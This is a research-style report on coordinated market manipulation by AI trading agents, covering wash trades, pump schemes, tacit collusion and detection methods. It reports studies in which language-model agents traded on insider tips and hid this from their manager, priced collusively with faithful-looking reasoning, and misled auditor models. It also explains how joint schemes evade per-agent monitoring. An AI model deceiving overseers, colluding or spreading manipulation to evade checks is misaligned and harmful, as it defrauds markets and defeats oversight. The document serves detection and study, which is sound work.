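# Coordinated market manipulation by several AI trading agents whose individual reasons look innocent

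## Trading agents, market abuse and the check of reasons against orders

Market manipulation is trading that gives other people a false picture of an asset's price or the demand for it. A coordinated scheme spreads that trading over several accounts or traders. AI trading agents add a new way to do this. Several agents, or several accounts under one agent, can fake volume, inflate a price or quietly stop competing with each other. Each agent can still give a sensible reason for every order it places, so someone who checks the agents one at a time may find nothing wrong.

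Most experiments with AI agents took place in simulated markets, while most evidence on schemes with many accounts comes from real markets, where people and simple bots ran the schemes. Findings from one do not necessarily apply to the other.

### Two kinds of trading agent

A trading agent is software that decides for itself which orders to place, whereas a conventional trading algorithm follows rules a programmer wrote in advance.

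A reinforcement-learning agent learns its own rules by trial and error. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used one of the simplest versions, Q-learning, in a simulated market. The agent keeps a table with a cell for every combination of market situation and order size. Each cell holds an estimate of the present and future profit from placing that order in that situation. After each trade, the agent moves one cell's estimate towards the result it just got. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training continues. The situation consists of three numbers (the last price, the asset's last true value and its present one), and the agent has no information about whom it trades against. Training produces a table of numbers that contains no stated reasons for the agent's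 orders.

Language-model agents produce a lot of text. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, describe them as running a loop in which they take in market information, store experience, reason about a decision, execute it and learn from the outcome. Some designs copy a trading firm, with separate models as analysts, trader and risk team. In the benchmark *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), every order includes a stock, a side (buy or sell), a size, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason, which is the agent's stated rationale. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on trading rewards. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, caution that the reward then shapes the reasoning text too, so the text is not a record of how the agent reached its decision.

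### Where the agents trade in late 2026

Ordinary investors already have access to trading agents. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the American broker opened them to all of its roughly 29 million customers at the end of September 2026. A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and instructs it in plain English. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through a more technical version available since May, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If all of those transactions came from those accounts, each account averaged about 200 a day. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. The German broker Scalable Capital does too, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).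 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns in the same article that agents can act beyond their authority.

Robinhood gives the agent a separate account and lets the customer cap how much it trades at a time and require their approval before each transaction. These are sensible precautions against one agent misbehaving, but none of them compares one customer's agent with another's.

Language models have also traded real money in public contests. In Alpha Arena, which Ren and colleagues summarise, six leading models traded crypto perpetuals (futures contracts without an expiry date) and gave a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan with each trade. Most lost money over the short season, and their confidence scores did not track their results.

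Professional desks are more hesitant. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that human traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. In banks, the obstacle seems to be less the models than the platforms and governance around them, according to *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’* (Lipsky, 2026). *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) presents the enthusiasts' argument that agents can help human managers analyse investments and risks at scale, which is a more modest job than placing orders alone. Reinforcement learning is more established. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, and Dou and colleagues describe leading hedge funds as increasingly adopting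 AI for trading.

No one knows how often these agents coordinate. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed records coordination across firms in a live market.

### Orders, prices and the market maker

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a quantity of an asset. An account's order flow is the sequence of its orders, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. The other party to many of these orders is a market maker, a firm that buys from sellers and sells to buyers at prices it sets. Heavy buying suggests to the market maker that the buyers have information it lacks, and also reduces its holdings of the asset, so it raises the price. Price impact is the amount by which an order moves the price.

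Suppose a market maker thinks a share is worth $100 and adds one cent for every share of net buying. Agents A and B each buy 200 shares, and everyone else's orders cancel out. Net buying is 400 shares, so both agents pay $104 per share. Each agent's order raised the price by $2, for the other agent's 200 shares as well as its own. In the model of Dou and colleagues, the market maker cannot see how much each agent contributed, because it observes only the total of the agents' orders and those of "noise traders", who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

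### Wash trades, pump schemes and collusion

In wash trading, the same party is on both sides of a trade. If someone sells 100 shares from one of their accounts to another and then buys them back at the same price, the market records 200 shares of volume, but nobody's risk has changed. This makes the market look more active to other traders than it is.

A pump scheme exploits price impact. The schemer buys, pushes the price up through those purchases or through promotion, and sells to the people who follow. If each order has a lasting effect on the price set by the market maker above, an account that buys 300 shares pays $103 per share. If followers then buy 500 shares, the price reaches $108. When the account sells its 300 shares, the price falls to $105, and the account sells at that price for a gain of $600. Without followers, the sale would bring the price back to $100 and the account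 would lose $900.

Collusion means that traders who ought to compete hold back for their common benefit. It is explicit when they agree to do so, and tacit when they keep profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. Dou and colleagues define a collusive outcome by behaviour alone, as one in which the traders earn more than they would under competition and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. Antitrust enforcement looks mainly for communication or shared intent, so tacit collusion may be legal.

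Measuring collusion takes two reference points. The competitive benchmark is the outcome when each trader maximises its own profit given what the others do, which economists call the Nash equilibrium. The cartel benchmark is the outcome when the traders act as one to maximise their joint profit. The collusion index places an observed profit between them:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

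Suppose agents A and B both know that the $100 share will pay out $106. If A buys *x* shares and B buys *y*, A earns (6 − 0.01(*x* + *y*)) dollars on each of its *x* shares. If each agent chooses its most profitable order given the other's, both buy 200 shares. As a cartel, they would buy 150 each, because the smaller total keeps the price down. The middle row of the table is an invented observation that falls between these two cases.

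| Outcome | Shares each agent buys | Price | Profit per agent | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 200 | $104.00 | $400.00 | 0 |
| Observed | 175 | $103.50 | $437.50 | 0.75 |
| Cartel benchmark | 150 | $103.00 | $450.00 | 1 |

In the worked example, the value is (437.50 − 400) / (450 − 400) = 0.75. The cartel is fragile. If B sticks to 150 shares, A maximizes its profit by buying 225, which raises A's profit to $506.25 and cuts B's to $337.50. Some collusive groups last because rivals enforce the arrangement by responding in a way that makes such a move unprofitable. Learning traders can arrive at this kind of enforcement on their own.

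In this example, an index of 0.75 means about 9% more profit than competition would give. Similarly, in simulations by Dou and colleagues with little noise trading, the index averaged about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive benchmark. The index measures the share of the available gain that the traders took, and that gain can be small. The index can also fall below zero when rivals undercut each other past the competitive benchmark, as Lee and Park (2026) note in *Faithful yet Collusive* for agents that set prices for goods.

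### Checking one agent's reasons against its orders

In a per-agent check, the agent writes down its order and its reason before the order executes, so that a reviewer, human or model, can test whether the order follows from the reason. For example, an agent that writes "earnings beat forecasts and the price has not yet moved" should be buying, in a size that suits its stated confidence. The reviewer also checks whether the order stays within the strategy and limits set by the agent's owner, and whether the facts in the reason match the data the agent had. The reviewer does not use any other agent's records.

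Research systems split this work between code and a language model. In *LiveMACE* (2026), code determines whether an order broke a rule. The model is then given that result and the agent's full reasoning, and scores whether the agent recognised the rule and reasoned about it.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, record a mismatch that comparing an agent's reasons with its orders would catch. A DeepSeek model was trading under simplified Chinese market rules, which forbid trades more than 10% away from the previous day's close. The share had closed at $102.30 and now stood at $118.10. In its rationale, the agent noted that the 15.4% rise far exceeded the 10% limit, proposed to take profits, and claimed that the order complied with all the rules. It then tried to sell 900 shares at a price above the $112.53 limit, and the simulator blocked the order. A reviewer could spot the mismatch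 using only the rationale, the order and the price limit.

Rationales can also mislead the reviewer. Luo and colleagues asked four language models to audit 256 recorded orders, half of which the simulator had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's rationale. When it was explicitly told to check the claims, it wrongly approved 2. The other three models showed no clear effect in either direction, so this may be a weakness of one model. None of the four models' wrong approvals involved a breach of the price band.

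All of these errors concern one account and its own limits. Orders in the *ReguSim* trading environment have no effect on the price, so an agent could not run a pump scheme or gain from holding back. Good results on such a test are therefore weak evidence about joint schemes, where a rationale can look innocent for different reasons.

An agent's stated reason may be true, and the agent may know of no scheme. Agent A in the table buys 175 shares where competition would have it buy 200, and it could honestly and correctly explain that larger orders move the price against it. If B has come to the same view, the pair earns three quarters of the cartel's extra profit, even though both explanations are correct. Lee and Park found something close to this in simulated pricing, though not in trading. They compared the rivals that each model mentioned in its reasoning with the rivals whose past prices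 statistically predicted its own. With three firms in the market, GPT-5 had the best match of the models tested, but it still priced above the competitive level.

Or a planner, human or software, may have given each agent a harmless-looking part. For example, the planner might tell one agent to build a position of 300 shares before noon and another, with the same owner, to raise cash by selling 300 shares before noon. Both agents report their instructions accurately, and together they carry out half of a wash trade. The planner can also influence agents through the information they receive. In a fictional example from Ren and colleagues, someone feeds an agent an altered headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker NVIDIA. The agent stores the belief that the outlook is good, buys 3,000 shares over the following days, and states its reason correctly.

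The rationale may also be false. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment, *Strategic Deception*, in which researchers put GPT-4 in charge of trades, pressed it for results and let it learn some inside information. In most runs the model traded on that information, and it usually left the information out when explaining the trade to its manager. Such a cover story can still fit the order, since "strong momentum" is a plausible reason to buy. A reviewer who also has the agent's incoming messages can find the tip and detect the lie. But the agent that buys 175 shares and the agents with the planner's instructions have not lied, so a closer reading of their rationales would not reveal a lie.

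## Why checking each agent separately misses a joint scheme

Even if every agent is truthful and the reviewer never makes a mistake, checking each agent separately may be unable to distinguish a joint scheme from ordinary trading. The scheme consists of how the agents' orders relate to one another, and one agent's record may not show that relation.

### Two agents, three worlds

Agents A and B trade the same share. In every period each agent receives a signal, "up" or "down", from its own data feed. "Up" and "down" are equally likely, whatever came before. The agent buys 100 shares on "up" and sells 100 on "down". It also writes a rationale, such as "My signal turned up, so I am buying 100 shares." Every rationale is true and fits its order.

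Three possible worlds differ only in how the feeds are connected. In the independent world, the feeds are unrelated. In the opposite world, the person who runs the feeds always sends B the reverse of A's signal, so B sells whenever A buys. In the same-side world, B always receives the same signal as A. Neither agent knows the other exists.

| | Independent | Opposite | Same-side |
|---|---|---|---|
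| Both buy | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| A buys, B sells | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| A sells, B buys | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Both sell | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| A buys (all cases) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B buys (all cases) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cross-agent correlation | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The correlation is easy to calculate here. If each purchase counts as +100 and each sale as −100, the correlation is the average product of A's and B's numbers across all periods, divided by 10,000. Real orders vary in size and timing, which makes the correlation harder to estimate.

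The effects on the market are very different. If one person owns both accounts, A and B can trade with each other in the opposite world, so 100 shares change hands every period while the owner's total holding stays the same, which is wash trading. In the same-side world, the owner buys or sells 200 shares at a time. The market maker in the earlier example moves the price by one cent per share, so these trades shift it by $2 every period, whereas independent agents' trades cancel out half the time. A limit of 100 shares per account would not prevent these $2 shifts.

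None of this appears in A's own record. Over ten periods A can produce 1,024 different sequences of purchases and sales, and each has the same 1-in-1,024 chance in every world, with the same rationales attached. A per-agent check uses only this record to flag or pass A, so it flags A equally often in every world. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest records, it also flags 5% of the records from the wash-trading scheme. The two rates stay equal even with a cleverer reviewer or a longer record.

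The same is true of B. A reviewer could check both agents and then compare the flags. In the same-side world the two agents place identical orders, so a fixed rule that looks only at orders flags both or neither. The rule raises at least one flag 5% of the time, against 9.75% in the independent world. But that reviewer is already comparing agents, and would do better to compare the orders directly, because independent agents take opposite sides in all ten periods only about one time in a thousand.

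### When one agent's record is enough

The argument holds only if A's record is equally likely in every world. It fails once the record contains something that depends on B or on whoever organises the scheme.

Coordination is easiest to find when it is arranged by message. If B's owner writes "sell whenever A buys", a reviewer can find the instruction in B's inbox without opening A's record. But reviewers do not always have access to the inbox. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual exchange built for ten agents, where the automatic check on each request covered messages the agent had sent but not those it had received.

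The counterparty's identity also helps, since A's trade confirmations could name B every time in the opposite world, unless the exchange keeps its traders anonymous. The price can help too. If the market maker starts each period at $100 and nobody else trades, A always buys at $102 in the same-side world and at $100 in the opposite world, while in the independent world it pays each price half the time. But a check made before the order executes cannot use that price, and in a busy market other people's orders would hide the effect of B's 100 shares.

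An agent may also give a reason that makes sense only if another agent cooperates. In the earlier collusion example, A buys 175 shares and explains that larger orders move the price against it. That is true, but it does not explain why A stops at 175. If nobody else is trading, a reviewer can infer from the price of $103.50 that B also bought 175 shares. Given B's order, A would have earned about $14 more by buying 212. Passing up the $14 makes sense if A expects B to hold back in return. With enough noise trading, the reviewer can no longer work out B's order, so A's explanation becomes hard to challenge.

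If a reviewer can inspect a language model's internals, they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) applies a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to each agent and combines the scores into statistics for the group. This may help when some agents know about the scheme. In the two-agent example, neither agent knows, and A's activations depend only on what A receives, so they are as uninformative as its orders. A probe could also score well merely by recognising an instruction to collude. The tests in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) include agents that receive such instructions and refuse them, which would show whether a probe has this flaw.

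### Faithful reasoning from agents that collude

The agents in the two-agent example know nothing of each other, but Lee and Park studied agents that watch their rivals closely and explain themselves at length. In each run, copies of one language model managed two or three competing firms selling similar products. For 300 rounds, each agent saw its own last price, its rivals' last prices and its profit so far, reasoned step by step and set a new price. One version of the prompt asked only for long-run profit, and the other added that a lower price might win customers. Each unit cost 1 to produce. With two firms, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92; with three firms, they were about 1.37 and 2.00.

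Lee and Park compared the causes each model stated with the causes visible in its behaviour. A separate language model extracted claims such as "my rival's price affects my profit" from the reasoning, and Lee and Park kept those that appeared in at least five rounds. When they checked 40 texts by hand, the extraction had an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of extracted claims that were correct with the share of real claims that were found. To find causes in the behaviour, they used Granger causality, supplemented by a second statistical method. Granger causality counts X as a cause of Y if past values of X improve a forecast of Y made from Y's own past. The cause match is 1 when the stated and behavioural links agree completely and 0 when they have none in common. With three firms, they used the simpler comparison of rivals described earlier, on the same scale.

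They also measured an intent gap between the agents' reasoning and their prices. They used keywords to class each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classed each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was close. The gap is 0 when reasoning and prices have the same mix of classes over the run, and 1 when the mixes do not overlap.

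The table gives averages over six to ten runs per model.

| Model | Collusion index, two firms | Cause match, two firms | Intent gap, two firms | Collusion index, three firms | Rival match, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
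| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 | −0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 | −0.68 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.59 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 | −1.57 | 0.33 |

In the table, models with a higher index do not tend to have a worse match, as they would if collusion depended on misleading reasoning. The rank correlation between index and match is 0.50 with two firms and 0.25 with three. Lee and Park report −0.30 for two firms, but their own averages for the nine models do not give that figure. Sonnet colludes most and has one of the worst matches, but GPT-5 has the best match in both settings and still earns more than it would under competition. These results do not support looking for colluders by their unfaithful reasoning, although samples this small cannot rule out a weak negative correlation.

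The two-firm index looks too high. Firms cannot on average earn more than the cartel profit, so an average above 1 should be impossible, but Sonnet averaged 1.04 under one prompt. The benchmarks seem to be the cause. Lee and Park report profits of 0.183 per firm under competition and 0.316 under a cartel, but their demand model and prices imply about 0.223 and 0.337. With those values, Sonnet's index falls to about 0.79, GPT-5's to 0.30 and Haiku's to 0.08, and Mistral's drops below zero. The three-firm benchmarks are nearly right. GPT-5 therefore remains both faithful and collusive, though less collusive with two firms than the published index indicates.

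Sonnet's poor match is weaker evidence. In a representative three-firm run, it reached a price near the cartel level within 20 rounds and stayed there, and a forecasting test can detect little when prices hardly move. In another such run, the Sonnet agents mentioned all their rivals, but the test found only one link between firms. Sonnet may have described its motives correctly while the test failed to detect them.

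A reviewer looking for signs of cooperation could have found some of the collusion by reading the models' reasoning. The Claude models stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, but the open models used no cooperative language. Lee and Park reasonably conclude that monitoring of reasoning cannot serve as a safeguard on its own. However, they measured whether the reasoning was faithful, and did not test how much collusion a monitor would miss.

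These agents set prices for goods, whereas a securities trader usually cannot see what each rival did and competes through the size and timing of orders as well as their price. The experiment also used identical copies of models now more than a generation old. It shows that accurate reasoning and collusion can coexist, but gives little evidence of how often they would in a financial market.

Lee and Park suggest testing agents with invented situations, such as a rival suddenly cutting its price. This shows the reviewer how an agent responds to events that aren't in its record, which comparing its stated reasons with its orders can't do. If an agent punishes every price cut, the test might reveal how a cartel sustains itself. It would find nothing in the two-agent example, where A and B respond to their signals in the same way in every situation.

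### What a check of one agent can catch

Misconduct that involves one agent's own information, account or limits is much easier to find than a joint scheme. In a well-known 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 played a trading system at a fictional firm. A colleague told it about a merger before the news was public. GPT-4 traded on the tip, then hid its reason when it had to explain the trade to its manager. According to Ren and colleagues, the strongest instruction against illegal trading cut the rate of insider trades almost to zero.

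GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones behave similarly in the same scenario. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran it on seven open models in *When Agents Collude*, testing agents alone and in teams of three. In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported on it. No prompt told them to use the tip, hide it or coordinate. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. In both settings, about 91% of the reports on those trades concealed the reason. The gap between single agents and teams was widest when the scenario put the agents under what the paper calls existential pressure but their instructions stressed ethics. Single agents then traded on the tip in 10% of runs and teams in 91%.

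Dividing the work made misconduct more likely but no harder to see. In the main team design, each agent passed on the whole message history, so the record of the agent that placed the order also contained the tip. Some agents stated the plan outright. When Amy asked a Llama model whether it had known about the merger, its private reasoning included "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response", and it told her that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity.

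Onyame and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading. After this training, the lie continued after a direct question in 30% of team runs, down from 62%, and a further stage of training cut the share to 15%. That would be a real improvement for a firm worried about insider trading, but it would not affect the two-agent example, because both agents there are already honest.

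It is harder to establish whether the models meant to deceive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. When she did not, the preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The possibility of misleading her therefore made a difference, although the effect nearly vanished for Qwen when the question was worded negatively. Explicitly telling the models to conceal the tip was much more effective than giving them a motive to, and added another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov argues that such behaviour does not show that a model has a deceptive aim of its own. A reviewer can still establish that the report contradicts the inbox without settling whether the model meant to deceive.

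Breaches of trading rules are simpler still. *ReguSim*, the simulator in which a DeepSeek model tried to sell above the price limit, records separately what an agent says, what it tries to do, what the rules stop it from doing and what a monitor can see. In Luo and colleagues' main trials, the simulator rejected 8.9% of the orders submitted by GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Astra's figure is low partly because it submitted no orders in 42.5% of sessions. An account's record can also reveal a breach that the agent could not have noticed. DeepSeek's order also broke a rule against reselling shares bought the same day, but the prompt had not told the model which shares those were.

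Joint patterns are a harder test. Luo and colleagues gave four models short extracts from synthetic trading records, including several accounts' orders, and asked whether a marked record belonged to a manipulation pattern. The models' overall F1 scores were between 61% and 71%, while a simple statistical classifier trained on 900 labelled examples reached 89%. The models' scores had been 8 to 18 points higher when account names hinted at each trader's role. Three of the four scored below 46% on pump schemes, in which accounts accumulate and sell together. They did better on wash trading, but that test used a single account that reversed its own trades. If the purchase and the sale came from two accounts, neither account would show that reversal.

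### The same problem in credit decisions

When banks use many automated components to approve loans, each component can also pass its own checks while the combined result fails. Three researchers at the bank Santander, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, distinguish rules for each component from requirements on the group. They include the absence of coordinated market manipulation in the group requirements, but their simulation concerns lending.

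It has 200 components and two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has a thin credit file, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each component lowers an applicant's score to allow for this:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

For example, two applicants could each have an estimate of 0.5, with the component's caution at 0.3. The uncertainty is 0.30 for the applicant with a full file and 0.65 for the one with a thin file, so their scores are 0.41 and 0.305. If the pass mark is 0.35, only the applicant with the full file gets a loan. The component passes the fairness check because applicants with equal scores receive equal decisions.

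During the simulation, a shared signal about loan losses makes the components more cautious. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points, yet no check fails. When the researchers add a monitor that tracks the gap and restricts the most cautious components, the gap stays at 5.2 points. The monitor has perfect, immediate information about the gap, which a bank would not have.

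The components respond to the same signal and make the same kind of adjustment without coordinating. A better check of one component could therefore have found the problem, because every component penalises thin files, so its own approvals would tend to show a gap between the groups. The fairness check failed because it tested whether equal scores led to equal decisions and ignored how the scores arose. In the case of agents A and B, however, no test of A's orders and reasons alone could detect the scheme, because those orders and reasons are equally likely with and without it.

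## Wash trading spread over several accounts

If two accounts pass the same shares back and forth, a list of their trades shows each one repeatedly buying back what it just sold to the other, which exposes the scheme. With a third account, the shares can move in a circle, so no account has to buy them back from the one it sold them to.

### The three-account ring

Suppose one person owns accounts A, B and C, and a separate agent trades for each. A holds 100 shares. It sells them to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A, always at $100. The market records a volume of 300 shares. Each account has bought 100 and sold 100, so its net position is unchanged. No account has bought shares from an account it sold to.

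Each agent can give an ordinary reason for both of its orders.

| Account | Reason for buying | Reason for selling |
|---|---|---|
| A | "My exposure is back under its limit and I still like the company." | "I am over my exposure limit, so I am reducing." |
| B | "More buyers than sellers are waiting, so the price should rise." | "The price has not moved in a minute, so I am closing the trade." |
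| C | "The price is below its average for the hour." | "The average has fallen to the current price, so the opportunity is gone." |

The agents' reasons may even be true, if the owner picked three strategies that trigger one after another. Someone who checked each agent separately would find a cautious investor and two unsuccessful short-term traders.

The owner has to get the accounts' orders to match, but traders on an exchange cannot normally choose whom they trade with. If the best waiting buyer bids $99.90 and the best waiting seller asks $100.10, A can offer its shares at $100 and B can take the offer at once. If an outsider takes it first, A has made a real sale and the shares leave the ring. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this an interception in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*. They studied Polymarket, a crypto-based exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a stated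 event happens. In one of its markets, two accounts passed 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour before an outsider apparently took the other side of an order.

They also found rings of three accounts. In January 2025, one account bought 63,000 "Yes" contracts on an American football result while a second bought the matching "No" contracts. The second sold its contracts to a third, and then the first and third sold theirs together. All three had closed their positions within two minutes, and no two accounts had traded with each other more than once.

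### How to find a ring

The simplest measure compares an account's net trading with its gross trading:

net-to-gross ratio = |shares bought − shares sold| / (shares bought + shares sold)

This ratio is 0/200, or zero, for each account in the ring and 1 for an investor who only buys. The measure needs only one account's record, but it also flags many innocent traders. Market makers try to finish with little inventory, as do arbitrageurs, who buy in one place and sell in another to profit from a price difference.

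The share of an account's volume that it trades with a particular group is more informative. A, B and C trade only with one another, and ordinary traders have no reason to be so selective. But the share is also 100% when the group is the whole market, so it is of little use until someone has picked out a small group to test.

To find such groups, researchers draw a graph with a point for each account and an arrow from seller to buyer for each trade. The ring appears as a loop of three arrows. Real schemes contain overlapping loops, so Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, searched for strongly connected groups, in which a path of arrows leads from every account to every other. Their method has three steps:

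1. Draw one graph for each crypto token and label each arrow with its number of trades.
2. Find the strongly connected groups and add one to each group's count. Then subtract one from every arrow, delete those that reach zero, and repeat until no arrows remain. A ring that turns 150 times gets a count of 150. Victor and Weintraud kept groups with a count of at least 100, since a few loops can arise by chance.
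3. Take a group's trades within an hour and add up each account's purchases and sales. If every account ends within 1% of the average trade size of where it began, label the trades as wash trades. Otherwise drop the last trade and try again. Repeat with windows of a day and a week.

Dropping trades from the end keeps the search short. Checking 20 trades this way takes about 20 attempts, while testing every combination would take about a million. However, one interception can upset the balance and hide the group. The search can also miss a ring whose accounts trade together only once before the owner replaces them.

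Sirolly and colleagues therefore do not require a loop. They give each account a starting score, which is the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it sold off almost everything it had built up. Then they update all the scores repeatedly until they settle:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × counterparties' average score, weighted by volume

The accounts in the ring start at 1 and stay there because they trade only with others that score 1. A market maker that closes its positions also starts at 1, but its score falls if it trades only with investors who buy and hold, since they start at 0. If those investors trade only with the market maker, its score settles at 0.67 and theirs at 0.33. If such investors intercept a tenth of a ring's volume, the ring's accounts still score about 0.94.

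The method flags a trade when both accounts score above a threshold. It picks the threshold for each market, between 0.80 and 0.99, so that flagged accounts trade as little as possible with unflagged ones. If flagged accounts would do more than a tenth of their trading with unflagged ones at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market.

The method works because most people on Polymarket do not close their positions all the time. In a market full of agents that sell everything before the end of the day, every starting score and every final score would be 1, whether or not the agent was honest. The method would need a different starting score for such agents.

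### Exchanges that hide the accounts

The graph methods all need account identities, which centralised crypto exchanges do not publish. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) instead examined trade sizes on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. They tested whether the first digits followed Benford's law, a pattern common in natural data, where 1 is the most frequent first digit and 9 the rarest. They also tested whether trades clustered at round sizes, as people's orders do, and whether very large trades became rarer with size at the rate known from other markets. The three regulated exchanges passed every test, while more than half of the unregulated ones failed at least half of the tests.

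Cong and colleagues also used round sizes to estimate how much volume was fake. On the regulated exchanges, about 30% of trades had round sizes. If another exchange reported 30 round trades and 270 others, about 70 of the 270 would count as honest and the other 200 as wash trades. They used a more careful version of this calculation and estimated that wash trading made up 77.5% of volume on the average unregulated exchange, or about 61% after allowing for differences between exchanges, such as age and web traffic.

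They checked the method by using two regulated exchanges to predict the third, where it estimated less than 5% wash trading. This suggests that the method raises few false alarms on regulated exchanges, but the check included no confirmed wash trades. The estimate also assumes that honest bots on unregulated exchanges choose round sizes as often as those on regulated ones. It doesn't show how many accounts took part, if any did. Victor and Weintraud suspect that the exchanges invented many of the reported trades.

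Confirmed cases are rare. Sirolly and colleagues describe a study in which Aloosh and Li obtained leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange. They tested statistical methods like Cong's on the trades in which the same account was both buyer and seller, which made up 1.4% of the volume. They found almost no volume in loops of several accounts, so the test provides little evidence about rings. Outsiders studying centralised exchanges must still rely on indirect evidence. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) identifies another possible clue, a large number of small trades without a matching rise in volume or price movement.

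### Exchanges that show the accounts

Decentralised exchanges settle trades on a public blockchain, which records the account, or wallet, on each side. Victor and Weintraud applied their search to almost nine million trades made on two of these exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta, from 2017 to May 2020, and found wash trades worth $159 million. Accounts trading with themselves produced about 85% of the wash volume on EtherDelta, while groups of two or more accounts produced about 85% of it on IDEX, where 659 accounts made more than 200,000 wash trades.

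Their labels apply the legal idea of trading without a change of position, and they had no outside evidence of who owned the accounts. They chose strict settings and present the total as a lower bound. Some matches could still be accidental, such as when two short-term traders happen to trade with each other repeatedly. Trade sizes on both exchanges looked natural, with the usual peaks at round amounts, so Cong's tests might have missed this activity.

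The Polymarket study is much larger, covering 67.7 million trades from November 2022 to October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported its first version in November 2025. Sirolly and colleagues classify about 24% of all contracts traded as likely wash trading. The weekly share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not verify identities, and users expected it to reward active traders with a new token.

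These percentages count contracts, and many cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on the Romanian presidential election, 326.5 million contracts changed hands for $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of them. The share of money involved in wash trading is therefore probably lower than 24%.

Sirolly and colleagues had no confirmed labels either, but they could follow direct payments between wallets, which the scoring method does not use. They traced the money in one network of 1,028 wallets back to a single wallet. The network had traded $407 million, almost all of it internally, and lost $511 in total. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading inside it. This is good evidence that the method catches large, closed schemes, but it does not show how many honest trades the method flags. The best sign that it flags few is that a fixed threshold of 0.80 finds almost nothing before June 2024,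 although honest traders were already active then.

They also compared their method with a version of Victor and Weintraud's loop search, using groups of wallets they had identified from payments, similar names and trading records. The table gives the share of each group's internal trading that each method flagged.

| Group | Wallets | Contracts traded | Flagged by scores | Flagged by loop search |
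|---|---|---|---|---|
| zhongxin | 492 | 517.1 million | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109.2 million | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 932.7 million | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 81.9 million | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21.1 million | 0.0% | 30.0% |

Overall, the loop search caught only 26.5% of the volume that the scores flagged, but it did far better on the TwoTrade group, which traded in rings of three. Some of those rings failed to close, which left wallets holding contracts until the event was decided. Those wallets had a starting score of zero and pulled their partners' scores below the threshold. In the monasa group, the central wallet kept at least 3,000 contracts throughout its repeated trades with the others. Sirolly and colleagues warn that wash traders could use such a buffer to evade their scoring method. Both methods would be worth running, since one may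 catch a scheme that the other misses.

The Fantasy group is the most relevant case for checks that examine one agent at a time. Its wallets mixed real trades with wash trades and sometimes held opposite bets until the result, so one wallet made a large profit and another lost the same amount. The average wallet gained or lost about $17,000, which looks like real risk, but the 514 wallets together made $1,347.

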